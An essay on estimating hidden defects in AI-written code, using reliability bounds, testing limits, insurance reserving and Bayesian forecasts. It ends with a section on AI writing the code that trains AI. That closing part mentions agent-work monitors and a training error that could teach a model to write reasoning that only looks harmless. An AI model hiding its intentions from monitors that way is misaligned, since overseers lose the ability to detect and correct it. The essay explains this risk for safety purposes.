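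Most vulnerabilities are never exploited, as far as anyone knows. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of the first 100,000 in 2026. If that share holds while the total doubles, the number exploited doubles too. The share may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest vulnerabilities and some attacks go unnoticed.

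### The worst case for a given count

The more often a defect causes failures, the sooner it is usually found. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction [of software]*, used this relationship to calculate the worst-case failure rate for a given number of defects.

Suppose a defect causes failures at a rate of r per hour, and someone repairs it as soon as it has caused one. The chance that it is still there after t hours of use is exp(−rt), so

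expected failures per hour from this defect = r × exp(−rt).

After 1,000 hours of use, 100 defects of the same kind would cause this many failures:

| Average time one defect takes to cause a failure | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per hour from 100 such defects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 0.037 |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 0.009 |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 0.001 |

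The worst defects are those that take about as long to cause a failure as the program has been in use. In mathematical terms, r × exp(−rt) is largest when r = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. For N defects, then,

expected failures per hour ≤ N / (et).

With 100 defects and 1,000 hours, the limit is 0.037 failures an hour, or one every 27 hours. This limit holds for any mixture of frequent and rare defects.

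If a team ships twice as many defects after half as much use, the limit is 200 / (e × 500), or 0.147, which is four times as high. This could easily happen to a team that uses AI to write twice as much code and releases it twice as fast, even if the code has no more defects per line than before.

N is the number of defects at the start of the t hours, including those found since. In the growth-curve example, the team had found 127 defects and the model estimated that 74 were left, so N is 201. Using 74 would count the benefit of testing twice, because the formula already allows for the defects that testing removes.

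The limit applies to the expected failure rate, so the rate for a particular program can exceed it. If all 100 defects were of the worst kind, about 37 would remain after the 1,000 hours on average, but the number could easily be anywhere from 27 to 46. With 46 remaining, the failure rate would be 0.046 an hour.

*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) lists the conditions for the formula. The program's use must stay the same, no two defects may cause the same failure, repairing one defect must not change how often the others cause failures, and someone must notice and repair every defect at its first failure. The last condition is the least realistic, but the formula can allow for delays. If each defect causes ten failures before someone repairs it, the limit is ten times as high, or 0.37 failures an hour in the example.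 This could happen when a maintainer has a long queue of unrepaired defects.

The formula also assumes that nobody adds new code. A project that merges changes every day can calculate a limit for each cohort of changes and add the limits together. Suppose three cohorts started with 50 defects each and have been in use for 1,000, 500 and 100 hours. Their limits are 0.018, 0.037 and 0.184 failures an hour, so the newest cohort accounts for 77% of the total. In a fast-moving project, most of the possible risk may come from code merged in the past few weeks.

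The true failure rate is probably well below the limit, since real defects don't all fail at the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, explain why the rates vary so much. A line of code runs only if the program takes the right branch at every decision leading to it, so its chance of running is the product of many probabilities. Such products tend to follow a log-normal distribution, which means the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The width of that curve, σ, was between 2.6 and 3.5 in seven data sets from IBM and Stratus products. With a σ of 3, about a third of the defects cause failures either more than 20 times as often as the median defect or less than a twentieth as often.

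If the rates do follow this distribution, the limit falls to

N / (√(2π) × σ × t).

For 100 defects, 1,000 hours and a σ of 3, this gives 0.013 failures an hour, or one every 75 hours. Bishop and Bloomfield tested the idea on a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. The distribution fitted how often each part of the code ran, and the 28 known defects they measured seemed to be spread evenly between frequently and rarely used parts. This was only one program, and nobody has shown that AI-written code has the same spread.

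A team that has recorded how often its program fails can usually get a better estimate of the current failure rate from those records. The worst-case formula is most useful before release, when a rough defect count may be all the team has. The limit it gives is proportional to N, so if N could be 4,600 or 32,000, as with the two overlap estimates from PROBE, the limit is uncertain by a factor of about seven.

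### What failure-free tests can prove

Testing can also put an upper bound on the risk without estimating the number of defects. If a program fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A team whose program has passed 1,000 such tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 0.3% of uses.

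Ron and colleagues compared 48 AI-written missile programs, each of which had passed 200 random tests before the main experiment. By this rule, passing those tests supports a failure probability of at most 1.5%. On the million inputs that followed, 27 programs never failed, 20 failed between 10 and 1,000 times, and the worst failed 10,469 times, or about 1%. All 48 stayed within the limit, but the 200 tests didn't distinguish the programs that never failed from the others, and even the worst program had a 12% chance of passing them.

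The rule requires a reliable way to recognize a wrong answer, and tests that match the operational profile and are independent of one another. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) reports signs, from experiments with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, that treating successive tasks in one session as independent makes reliability estimates overconfident. Ordinary programs that keep data from one request to the next may have the same problem, because one bad record can cause a series of failures.

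Changing the code weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. In a project that merges changes daily, each version is replaced before it has run that long.

For ordinary software, enough testing is practical. To support a failure probability of one in 10,000, a program has to pass 30,000 tests, which takes a little over eight hours at one test a second. But for critical systems in airliners, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The target is this strict because failures add up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that, at that rate, a system has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many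 such systems.

No test can demonstrate that level directly. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who has seen a program run for t hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. A 50% chance of running for a billion hours without a failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

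Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculate that a test would run for 1.14 million years on average before the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Growth curves don't shorten the testing. For one of the programs that Nagel and Skrivan tested, the curve predicted that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd defect alone would take about 340,000 years.

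Faster testing helps with programs that rarely receive input. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate of the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time over real use.

A good track record isn't enough either. If a way of developing software has met its target ten times out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it a 92% chance of meeting it again, provided that the next program is similar to the earlier ones. The same calculation would apply to an AI agent that had written ten flawless programs.

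Strong evidence that a program has no dangerous defects would help much more. Bishop and Bloomfield's 2002 paper describes a program with a 90% chance of having none and a 10% chance of having one. If it has run for t hours without a failure, its chance of surviving another t hours is at least 97.5%, compared with 50% for a program about which nothing else is known. Its chance of survival never drops below 90%, however long it runs. An estimate of so few defects is believable only for a small program, or when the forecaster counts only the defects that could cause serious harm.

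### The chance that the next test finds something new

Even when nobody can estimate how many defects are left, a tester can estimate the chance that the next test will find something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. It uses only the discoveries that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next test finds something new ≈ discoveries seen exactly once / number of tests.

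Suppose a tester has run a million random inputs and 50 kinds of behavior have each appeared only once. The chance that the next input reveals a new kind is about 50 in a million, or one in 20,000. This is because each of the million inputs was equally likely to come last, and only 50 of them would have revealed a new kind if they had, since no other input showed the same behavior.

The estimate works even if the number of possible findings has no limit. The model that fitted Luna's ten searches of the PROBE code has no finite total, but dividing the roughly 2,950 findings that appeared only once by the ten searches still gives an estimate of about 295 new findings for an eleventh search.

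Many defects can remain even when the chance of discovering one is low. One defect that random inputs trigger once in a million tests gives the same chance of discovery as 1,000 defects that are each triggered once in a billion.

Marcel Böhme applied this method to fuzz testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing like a biologist's search for new species. Each random input is a sample, and each part of the program, or path through it, that an input reaches is a species. If a fuzz test has found no crashes, counting the crashes seen once gives a risk of zero, which is too optimistic. A tester can instead estimate the chance of reaching new code, which is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash if every undiscovered crash lies in code that no input has reached yet.

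That reasoning fails for Bloch's binary search. Even a search of a short list runs the faulty line, so a fuzz test would count that line as explored long before any input was large enough to trigger the defect.

Another problem, described by Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), is that the usual estimate of residual risk is far too low for tools such as AFL++. These tools build on earlier inputs, so they become better at finding defects as they run, and the estimate ignores this improvement. A tester who relies on the estimate may stop when the test should have run many times longer. Even the paper's corrected estimates give only the chance that the tool will find a defect, which can be very different from the chance that a user will.

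### Attackers, new uses and shared defects

All these calculations assume that failures happen by accident, but attackers choose their inputs. Suppose a program crashes only when a 64-bit number has one particular value. Random inputs would trigger the defect about once in 18 quintillion tries, so it would count as practically harmless under the worst-case formula. An attacker who reads the code can send the right number on the first attempt. Zhao therefore says that reliability figures can't replace a separate assessment of security.

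The number of defects may matter more for vulnerabilities than for accidental failures, because an attacker needs only one. If a program had 100 hidden vulnerabilities, each with an independent 1.4% chance of being exploited, attackers would have a 76% chance of exploiting at least one. This is only an illustration, because the 1.4% comes from publicly known vulnerabilities in all kinds of products, and a hidden one in a bank's payment system could have a very different chance of being exploited.

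A change in how people use a program can also invalidate the evidence from its tests. Suppose a program passes 3,000 tests, of which 2,970 are ordinary requests and 30 are imports of large files. The limit for this mix is a failure in 0.1% of uses. For a customer who only imports large files, only the 30 import tests are relevant, so the limit is 10%. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo) shows how to adjust such limits when actual use differs from the tests.

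The worst-case formula needs a similar correction. Bishop and Bloomfield ran the space agency's program with two mixes of inputs, and some parts of the code ran about ten times as often with one mix as with the other. If a new use made every defect cause failures ten times as often, the limit in the example would rise from 0.037 to 0.37 failures an hour.

Running many copies of the same program can reveal defects faster. If 1,000 customers run it for 1,000 hours each, report every failure and all receive each repair at once, the program gains a million hours of use. The limit for each customer falls from 0.037 to 0.000037 failures an hour, but the limit for all 1,000 customers combined is still 0.037, the same as for a single customer running the only copy.

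Copies of the same code are dangerous because they can all fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have one each year, and almost never more than 25. If all the companies share one defect with a 1% chance of being triggered everywhere at once, the average is still ten failures a year, but on average 99 years out of 100 have none and in the other year all 1,000 companies have one.

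Littlewood and Strigini note that American telephone switches had reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The switches involved all ran the same faulty software, and as one recovered, it set off failures in others.

AI can spread a defect without anyone copying code, because models repeat their mistakes, even in different programming languages. Ron and colleagues could compare 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues examined faulty AI-written programs by hand and found that even programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

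Such defects may be harder to remove than a defect in a shared library. When developers repair the library, every program that uses it can install the same fix. If a model has written the same flaw into 1,000 separate programs, someone has to find and repair it in each one, and an attacker who understands the flaw can look for it in all of them.

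## Can the evidence be combined into one forecast?

A forecaster can combine the evidence by dividing the code into cohorts and doing the same calculation for each one:

defects in the cohort = thousands of lines merged × hidden defects per thousand lines

expected finds so far = defects in the cohort × share that normally surfaces by this age

still hidden = defects in the cohort − defects found so far.

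Field studies of AI-written code give a range for the defect rate, studies of detection delays give the share of defects found by the time code reaches a given age, and the project's own bug reports give the number found so far. These can be combined for each group of code written around the same time, and adding up the groups gives an estimate of the number of defects still hidden.

The closest published model for software is probably a simulation by Google (2024). It follows a team that writes more and more of its new code in languages that prevent memory errors and leaves its old code mostly alone. In the final year, memory vulnerabilities drop sharply, although the amount of unsafe code is still growing. This happens because vulnerabilities in the model have a half-life, so old code becomes safer as people find them, and most of the danger comes from new code.

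The rest of this section uses an invented project with three quarterly cohorts. In the past, people found about 2 defects per thousand lines of its code within nine months of merging.

| Cohort | Lines merged | Found after one quarter | After two quarters | After three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| B | 66,000 | 66 | 105 | |
| C | 100,000 | 140 | | |

### The insurers' method

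Insurers have to fill in the same kind of table. A driver who crashes in December may not report it until January, but the insurer already owes the money. Insurers call such claims "incurred but not reported", and the software blogger fffej compared hidden bugs to them in an August 2026 essay. Actuaries arrange claims in a table with a row for each accident year and a column for each year of delay, which *Loss Reserving*, a chapter of an open textbook, calls a run-off triangle.

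The standard way to complete the triangle is the chain-ladder method, which Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, calls probably the most popular method for this task. It assumes that young cohorts will grow by the same factors as older ones did. In the example,

growth from the first to the second quarter = (48 + 105) / (30 + 66) = 1.59

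growth from the second to the third quarter = 60 / 48 = 1.25.

Cohort B should therefore reach 105 × 1.25, or about 131 defects, by the end of its third quarter. Cohort C should reach 140 × 1.59 × 1.25, or about 279. People have already found 245 of these, which leaves about 165 to be found.

That figure covers only the first nine months after each merge. Even Cohort A, the oldest, has no fourth-quarter data yet, so the table contains no information about later discoveries. There could be many, since half of the repaired Linux kernel defects in Qu's data had lasted more than about eight months.

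The factors are also uncertain. The factor of 1.25 depends on the 12 defects found in cohort A's third quarter, and chance could easily have made that 6 or 19, which would change the forecast for C to 251 or 312. In one of Mack's examples, from mortgage guarantee insurance, claims grew elevenfold on average between the first and second year. The standard error for the newest year was 133% of the estimate, compared with 26% for all years together. New code has the same problem, because the cohort with the most hidden defects usually has the shortest record.

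Mack warns that these standard errors leave out the possibility that the model is wrong or that the future will be unlike the past. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) shows how much this can matter by applying the method to two sets of insurance data with known outcomes. For accident claims, the estimate was 5% too low, well within the stated error. For liability claims, it was 27% too low, more than twice the stated error. Part of that shortfall came from claims that nobody had reported yet.

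AI could easily make the future of software unlike its past. fffej expects the amount of code to grow faster than its use, so each piece of code will be used less and its bugs will take longer to surface. If a company doubles its code while its customers use the software 10% more, the average line gets 55% as much use as before.

The chain ladder is very sensitive to this. Its factors imply that about half of the defects that surface within nine months do so in the first three months. If C's defects surface half as fast, the 140 found so far are a quarter of the comparable total, so C's estimated total doubles from 279 to 558. The number still to come from B and C together rises from 165 to about 444, though these defects would also take longer than nine months to appear.

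A project that records exposure can reduce this error by measuring a cohort's age in hours of use or test runs instead of quarters. If C has had half as much use per line as A had at the same age, the forecaster can compare C now with A halfway through its first quarter.

### How growth hides defects

Fast growth also makes new code look better than it is. Suppose the number of defects introduced each month, I, grows at a rate g, and people find a share h of the hidden defects, H, each month. Eventually the hidden stock grows at the same rate as the code, so it rises by gH a month. By the stock identity, it also rises by I − hH. Therefore

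gH = I − hH

H = I / (g + h)

discoveries per month = hH = I × h / (g + h).

If people find 5% of the hidden defects each month and the amount of new code grows by 10% a month, discoveries are 5/15, or one third, of the number introduced that month. Here is the same share for other rates:

| Growth of new code per month | 2% of hidden defects found per month | 5% found | 10% found |
|---|---|---|---|
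| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 29% | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% | 33% | 50% |

Dividing this month's bug reports by this month's new lines gives a defect rate that is too low by the same factor. Suppose a company writes a constant amount of human code each month and a rapidly growing amount of AI-written code, with equally many defects per line. If the amount of AI-written code grows 10% a month and 5% of the remaining defects are discovered each month, the AI-written code will appear to have a third as many defects per line as the human code. Growth this fast is plausible. The company that He and colleagues studied nearly doubled its merged pull requests per engineer in ten months, which is about 7% growth a month.

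Bug reports keep rising after growth stops. If the project is introducing 300 defects a month at that point, people are finding 100 a month and 2,000 are hidden. If it keeps introducing 300 a month, people will be finding about 192 a month a year later. Eventually they will find 300 a month, with 6,000 hidden. A manager who sees bug reports nearly double in a year will probably suspect that the code has become worse, but the reports are rising only because defects are found some time after they are introduced.

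Epidemiologists face the same bias at the start of an outbreak. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* gives an example in which cases double every two weeks and each death is recorded three weeks after the case. Dividing deaths so far by cases so far then makes the disease look 2.8 times less deadly than it is.

Growth also shortens the observed delays. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* distinguishes between following cases forward from infection and tracing them backward from a later event. For defects, working forward means starting with all the code merged in one month and waiting for defects to be found, while working backward means starting with all the defects found in one month and looking up when each one entered the code. If people find 5% of the hidden defects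 each month, the true average delay is 20 months. But in a project that grows by 10% a month, the defects found in any one month are only about 7 months old on average, because most of the code is young.

The chain ladder avoids this mistake because it compares cohorts at the same age, but it can't make up for the lack of old code. In the same growing project, almost 60% of the hidden defects are in code less than six months old.

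### A Bayesian forecast

The chain ladder ignores how much code each cohort contains. Based on the project's history, cohort C should have about 200 defects that surface within nine months, and about 100 should have appeared in the first quarter. People found 140. What this means for the number still hidden depends on the explanation:

- Perhaps C has 200 defects, as expected, and people found them faster than usual. Then 60 remain.
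- Perhaps C has more defects than expected, and people found them at the usual pace. Then 139 remain, as in the chain-ladder forecast.

Each extra bug report is a reason to expect fewer later in the first case and more in the second. Insurers often compromise with the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, published in 1972. It keeps the original expectation for defects that haven't surfaced yet, so half of the expected 200, or 100 defects, remain. This is sensible for the newest cohort, because a few months of data are too little to outweigh the history.

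A Bayesian forecast can keep all these possibilities open. The forecaster starts with several combinations of defect count and discovery speed, gives each a weight, and then raises the weight of those that predicted the observed finds well. Suppose C could have 200, 280 or 560 defects, with starting weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The share that surfaces in the first quarter could be 70%, 50% or 25%, with weights of 20%, 60% and 20%. That makes nine combinations, and three of them predict exactly 140 finds:

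| Defects in C | Share found in the first quarter | Weight before the count | Weight after the count | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 10% | 31% | 60 |
| 280 | 50% | 18% | 56% | 140 |
| 560 | 25% | 4% | 13% | 420 |
| Six other combinations | | 68% | less than 1% | |

The average forecast is 150 hidden defects, but there is about a one-in-eight chance that 420 are hidden. The 140 finds rule out the other six combinations but fit these three equally well, so the forecast depends on the starting weights. Another quarter of data would help choose among them. If people keep finding the same share of the remaining defects, they would find about 42, 70 or 105 next quarter, depending on which combination is correct, and those counts are easy to tell apart.

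Treating the discovery speed as known would give false confidence. *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a formula for estimating the number of cases not yet reported from the number reported so far and the share normally reported by then. For cohort C, the formula gives an estimate of 139 more defects, with a 95% range of about 108 to 173. That range accounts for chance but not for whether C's defects surface unusually fast or slowly.

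A full version would also give ranges to the other uncertain numbers, such as the share of bug reports that are false alarms, and calculate the forecast for thousands of combinations of values. It would have to treat some errors as common to all cohorts. If discovery is slower than the forecaster thinks, it is probably slower in every cohort, so adding more cohorts won't average the error out.

Bayesian methods have improved insurers' forecasts somewhat. Meyers (2019), in *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models*, tested several methods on 200 triangles with known outcomes. When the data included claims adjusters' estimates of future payments, the chain ladder's ranges were too narrow. A simple Bayesian model did better, but its ranges were still too narrow. When the data covered only payments already made, both methods tended to overestimate losses. Meyers uses starting ranges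 wider than his own beliefs would suggest because "one should leave room for surprises". The same advice applies to AI-written code, which has a much shorter history.

### Estimating the share that everyone missed

Even a perfect chain-ladder forecast covers only the defects that people will find if they keep using and testing the code as before. Capture-recapture can help estimate the rest. Users and testers found 60 defects in cohort A. Suppose AI reviewers now search the same code as it was at the merge, before any repairs, and find 20 real defects, 12 of them among the 60.

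If the two searches are independent, the 60 known defects are about 60% of the total, so cohort A had about 100. Actuaries would call the ratio of 100 to 60 a tail factor, a final multiplier for defects that surface after the triangle ends. Applying the same factor to the other cohorts gives about 784 defects in all three. People and AI reviewers have found 313, so about 471 are still hidden, almost three times the chain-ladder figure of 165.

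The second search found only 20 defects, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which means between about 270 and 990 defects are hidden. Mack, in *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, shows how to include the uncertainty of a tail factor in the overall error. Dependence between the searches adds more uncertainty. If the odds ratio were 5 instead of 1, cohort A would have had about 228 defects, not 100.

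A team shouldn't assume that a search will find the same share of defects in its project as in another. In the PROBE experiments, Paina and colleagues found large differences in this share between projects, which the number of known defects did not explain. Averaged over the AI models, the searches found 3% of the maintainers' defects in sqlglot and 41% in LiquidJS.

Planted defects can help check whether defects in new code are surfacing more slowly. The team can plant similar defects in test copies of cohorts A and C and run its usual tests on both for the same length of time. If the tests find 40% of the planted defects in A but 20% in C, the forecaster has a reason to take the doubled figure for C seriously. This check covers only defects that tests can find, since no customer uses the test copies.

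### What the data cannot settle

Even excellent records would leave some questions open, such as whether a steady rise in bug reports comes from worse code or better search. *Replicating and extending chain-ladder via an age-period-cohort structure* (2023) recasts the chain ladder as a hazard model and adds cohort and calendar-period effects. For defects, the cohort effect would represent the quality of the code, the period effect how hard people searched, and the age effect the normal delay.

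The date of a discovery is always the merge date plus the age of the code. *Generalized Log-Normal Chain-Ladder* (2018) explains that this makes it impossible to separate the effects of merge date, code age and discovery date. Suppose each new cohort produces 10% more bug reports than the previous one did at the same age. Each cohort may have 10% more defects than the last. Or all cohorts may have the same number of defects, while search becomes 10% more effective every quarter and defects become harder to find as code ages, which cancels out the better search within each cohort. Both explanations predict the same numbers in every cell of the table.

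Sudden changes are easier to identify. Cohort B grew by a factor of 1.59 in the latest quarter, close to cohort A's 1.6 at the same age one quarter earlier, so there is no sign of a jump. If a new AI reviewer had doubled the number of discoveries that quarter, B would have risen from 66 to about 145 defects, a factor of 2.2. *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) includes a formal test for such calendar-year effects. To separate steady trends, the team needs outside information, such as the results of running one fixed AI model on the code every quarter.

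The most important unknown is the number of defects that no user, test or reviewer can find. If a forecaster adds 1,000 such defects to the model, the predicted number of bug reports and the predicted overlap between reviewers stay the same. Data on bug reports and reviewer overlap therefore can't show whether the right number is zero, 1,000 or a million. These defects may still matter, because a change in how people use the program can expose them, as happened when lists grew long enough to break Java's binary search.

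Coding agents are particularly weak on the defects that are hardest to notice. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), 11 models solved an average of 60.7% of their programming tasks but anticipated only 14.8% of the defects that had later come to light. They anticipated 18.5% of the defects that cause an error message, 12.5% of those that silently produce a wrong answer, and 2.1% of the hardest defects. The tests measured how well the models anticipated defects while writing code, not how well they could find them in review, but silent defects are also difficult for users to notice.

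A forecaster should therefore say which defects the forecast covers. Someone can check a forecast that people will find between 110 and 420 more defects in this code by the end of next year, but an estimate that the code contains 471 hidden defects is checkable only if the forecaster specifies who could find them and how.

### Earlier attempts

Nobody appears to have published a forecast that combines cohorts, detection delays and reviewer overlap for AI-written code. fffej's essay makes the comparison with insurance but contains no calculation. Several projects have combined some of these parts.

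Two papers from 2014 combine expert judgment with a company's own defect data. *Transparent Combination of Expert and Measurement Data for Defect Prediction* reviews reliability growth models, capture-recapture and COQUALMO. It points out that the first two need data from the round of testing or inspection they evaluate, so a manager can't use them to plan that round. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* mentions an earlier comparison in which curves fitted to inspection data were less accurate than capture-recapture. Both papers treat the methods as alternatives and don't use the output of one as input to another.

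Dey and Chakraborty (2022), in *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling*, use a Bayesian model that allows for bugs of different sizes to estimate a program's reliability and its total number of bugs together. The model estimated the correct values well in simulations, and they also applied it to two real sets of test data. But it models testing and doesn't follow successive cohorts of new code.

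Researchers have applied the insurers' approach to one problem in computer security. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) uses it to model data breaches that have happened but have not yet been reported. A breach is a single event with a date, so it is easier to model than a defect that someone has to trace to a particular change in the code.

### A fair test

The combined forecast is plausible, but a forecaster could easily tune its many adjustable parts to fit past data. A fair test needs dated forecasts that nobody can change afterwards. On a fixed day, the forecaster would publish a range for the number of defects that people will find in each project's existing code over the next three, six and twelve months, with separate ranges for AI-written and human-written code.

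The forecaster should build the model on some cohorts and projects and set others aside to test it once it is finished. The test should compare the model with simpler forecasts, such as the plain chain ladder or the assumption that next quarter will bring as many bug reports as the last one. If the combined model isn't more accurate than these, its extra parts aren't worth keeping.

The rules for counting must also be final before the test begins. Rahman and colleagues reran the designs of five published studies on their own data and found that a single choice of method could change the result of each. They also cite research on the standard way of tracing a bug fix to the change that introduced the bug, which found that using a different program to compare two versions of a file changed the answer for 6% to 13% of fixes. Tracing may also become harder as code ages and developers move or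 rewrite it. Paina and colleagues note that this could distort the apparent timing of repairs and make discovery seem to slow down when it had not.

Most of the necessary records are cheap to keep from the start and hard to reconstruct later:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Date and size of every merge, and of later deletions | Shows how much of each cohort is still in use |
| Who wrote the change: a person, an AI model (with its version) or both | Allows a fair comparison of AI-written and human code |
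| Dates of the first report, the confirmation and the repair | Separates time hidden from time waiting for repair |
| The change that introduced each defect | Assigns the defect to the right cohort |
| How someone found it: use, tests, human review or AI review (with the model's version) | Reveals jumps in search and allows overlap estimates |
| Hours of use, test runs and review for each part of the code | Measures exposure |

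We can score each forecast twice, first using the exposure (the amount of testing and use) that the forecaster expected, and then using the exposure that took place. Suppose the forecast was 100 defects, and people found 200 after doing twice as much testing as planned. The forecaster may have modeled the defects about right and mainly misjudged how much testing would be done.

The researchers can check the ranges with the method Meyers applied to insurers. For each forecast, they find where the actual result fell in the predicted range. If the ranges are right, about 10% of results will be above the forecast's 90th percentile, about 10% below its 10th, and the rest spread evenly in between. One result at the 86th percentile, as in Meyers's worked example, is no cause for concern, but forty such results out of fifty would be.

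This requires many projects. Meyers compares the actual spread of results with an even one and allows a maximum gap of 19.2 percentage points for 50 forecasts and 9.6 for 200. On the data that included adjusters' estimates, the chain ladder passed for three of the four types of insurance, with 50 triangles each and gaps between 14 and 17 points. When he combined all 200 triangles, it failed with a gap of 15.4 points. A test on a few dozen software projects could likewise miss serious overconfidence.

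The forecasts should also start on several different dates. If all 200 start on the same date and a much stronger AI model appears a month later, people will suddenly find more defects in every project, and the forecasts will fail for the same reason.

Counting bug reports tests only the forecast of how many defects people will find. To test the estimate of how many remain hidden, researchers could save a copy of each project on the day of the forecast and search it a year later with detectors developed in the meantime. If the estimate was 100 hidden defects and the new search confirms 300, the estimate was far too low. If the search finds only 50, the estimate might still be right, since the new detectors will have missed some too.

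## What follows when AI writes the code that builds AI?

AI companies use their own models to write much of the code that trains, tests and runs the next ones. This code is among the fastest-growing anywhere, so most of its defects have not had time to surface. These defects can also do unusual damage, because a defect in a training program can change what a model learns, and a defect in a test can make a bad model look good. The bad model may then help build its successor.

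### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes its more recent figure from a securities filing. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The filing reports an increase of more than 45 times for the third quarter, though the two figures may use different measures.

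Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, so the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But the number of new hidden defects depends on both.

Claude also leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to an estimate the company published in September (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share was under 1% in February, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then graded the degree of automation, so the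 26% is Claude's judgment of its own role.

OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. These are the results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, as summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Kind of task | Period | Finished without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
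| | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | August to mid-October | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March does not measure ability alone.

AI-written code can have many hidden defects even when the reported success rate is high. Anthropic counts a coding session as successful if a Claude judge decides that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, so a defect that nobody noticed during the session would not lower the rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may well include many of the subtle errors.

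People see only a small part of this work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and about 50 of those reach a human, according to IT之家. The monitors check for dangerous behavior rather than ordinary bugs, and a human who sees 50 records a week will not come across many bugs by chance.

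### Crashes, worse models and false measurements

Defects in AI development differ in how they come to light:

| Effect of the defect | Usual sign |
|---|---|
| It stops a training run | The run crashes |
| It quietly makes a model or service worse | Scores fall or users complain |
| It corrupts a measurement, such as a test, a training reward or a monitor | Often none |

Crashes are the easiest failures to deal with. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days.

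A drop in quality can go on for weeks. In a postmortem published in September 2025, Anthropic described an error that began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. Its own tests had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

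Corrupted measurements are harder to notice because everything appears to work. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the training reward also depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Developers who want to rely on the reasoning therefore have to keep it out of the reward calculation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to that calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

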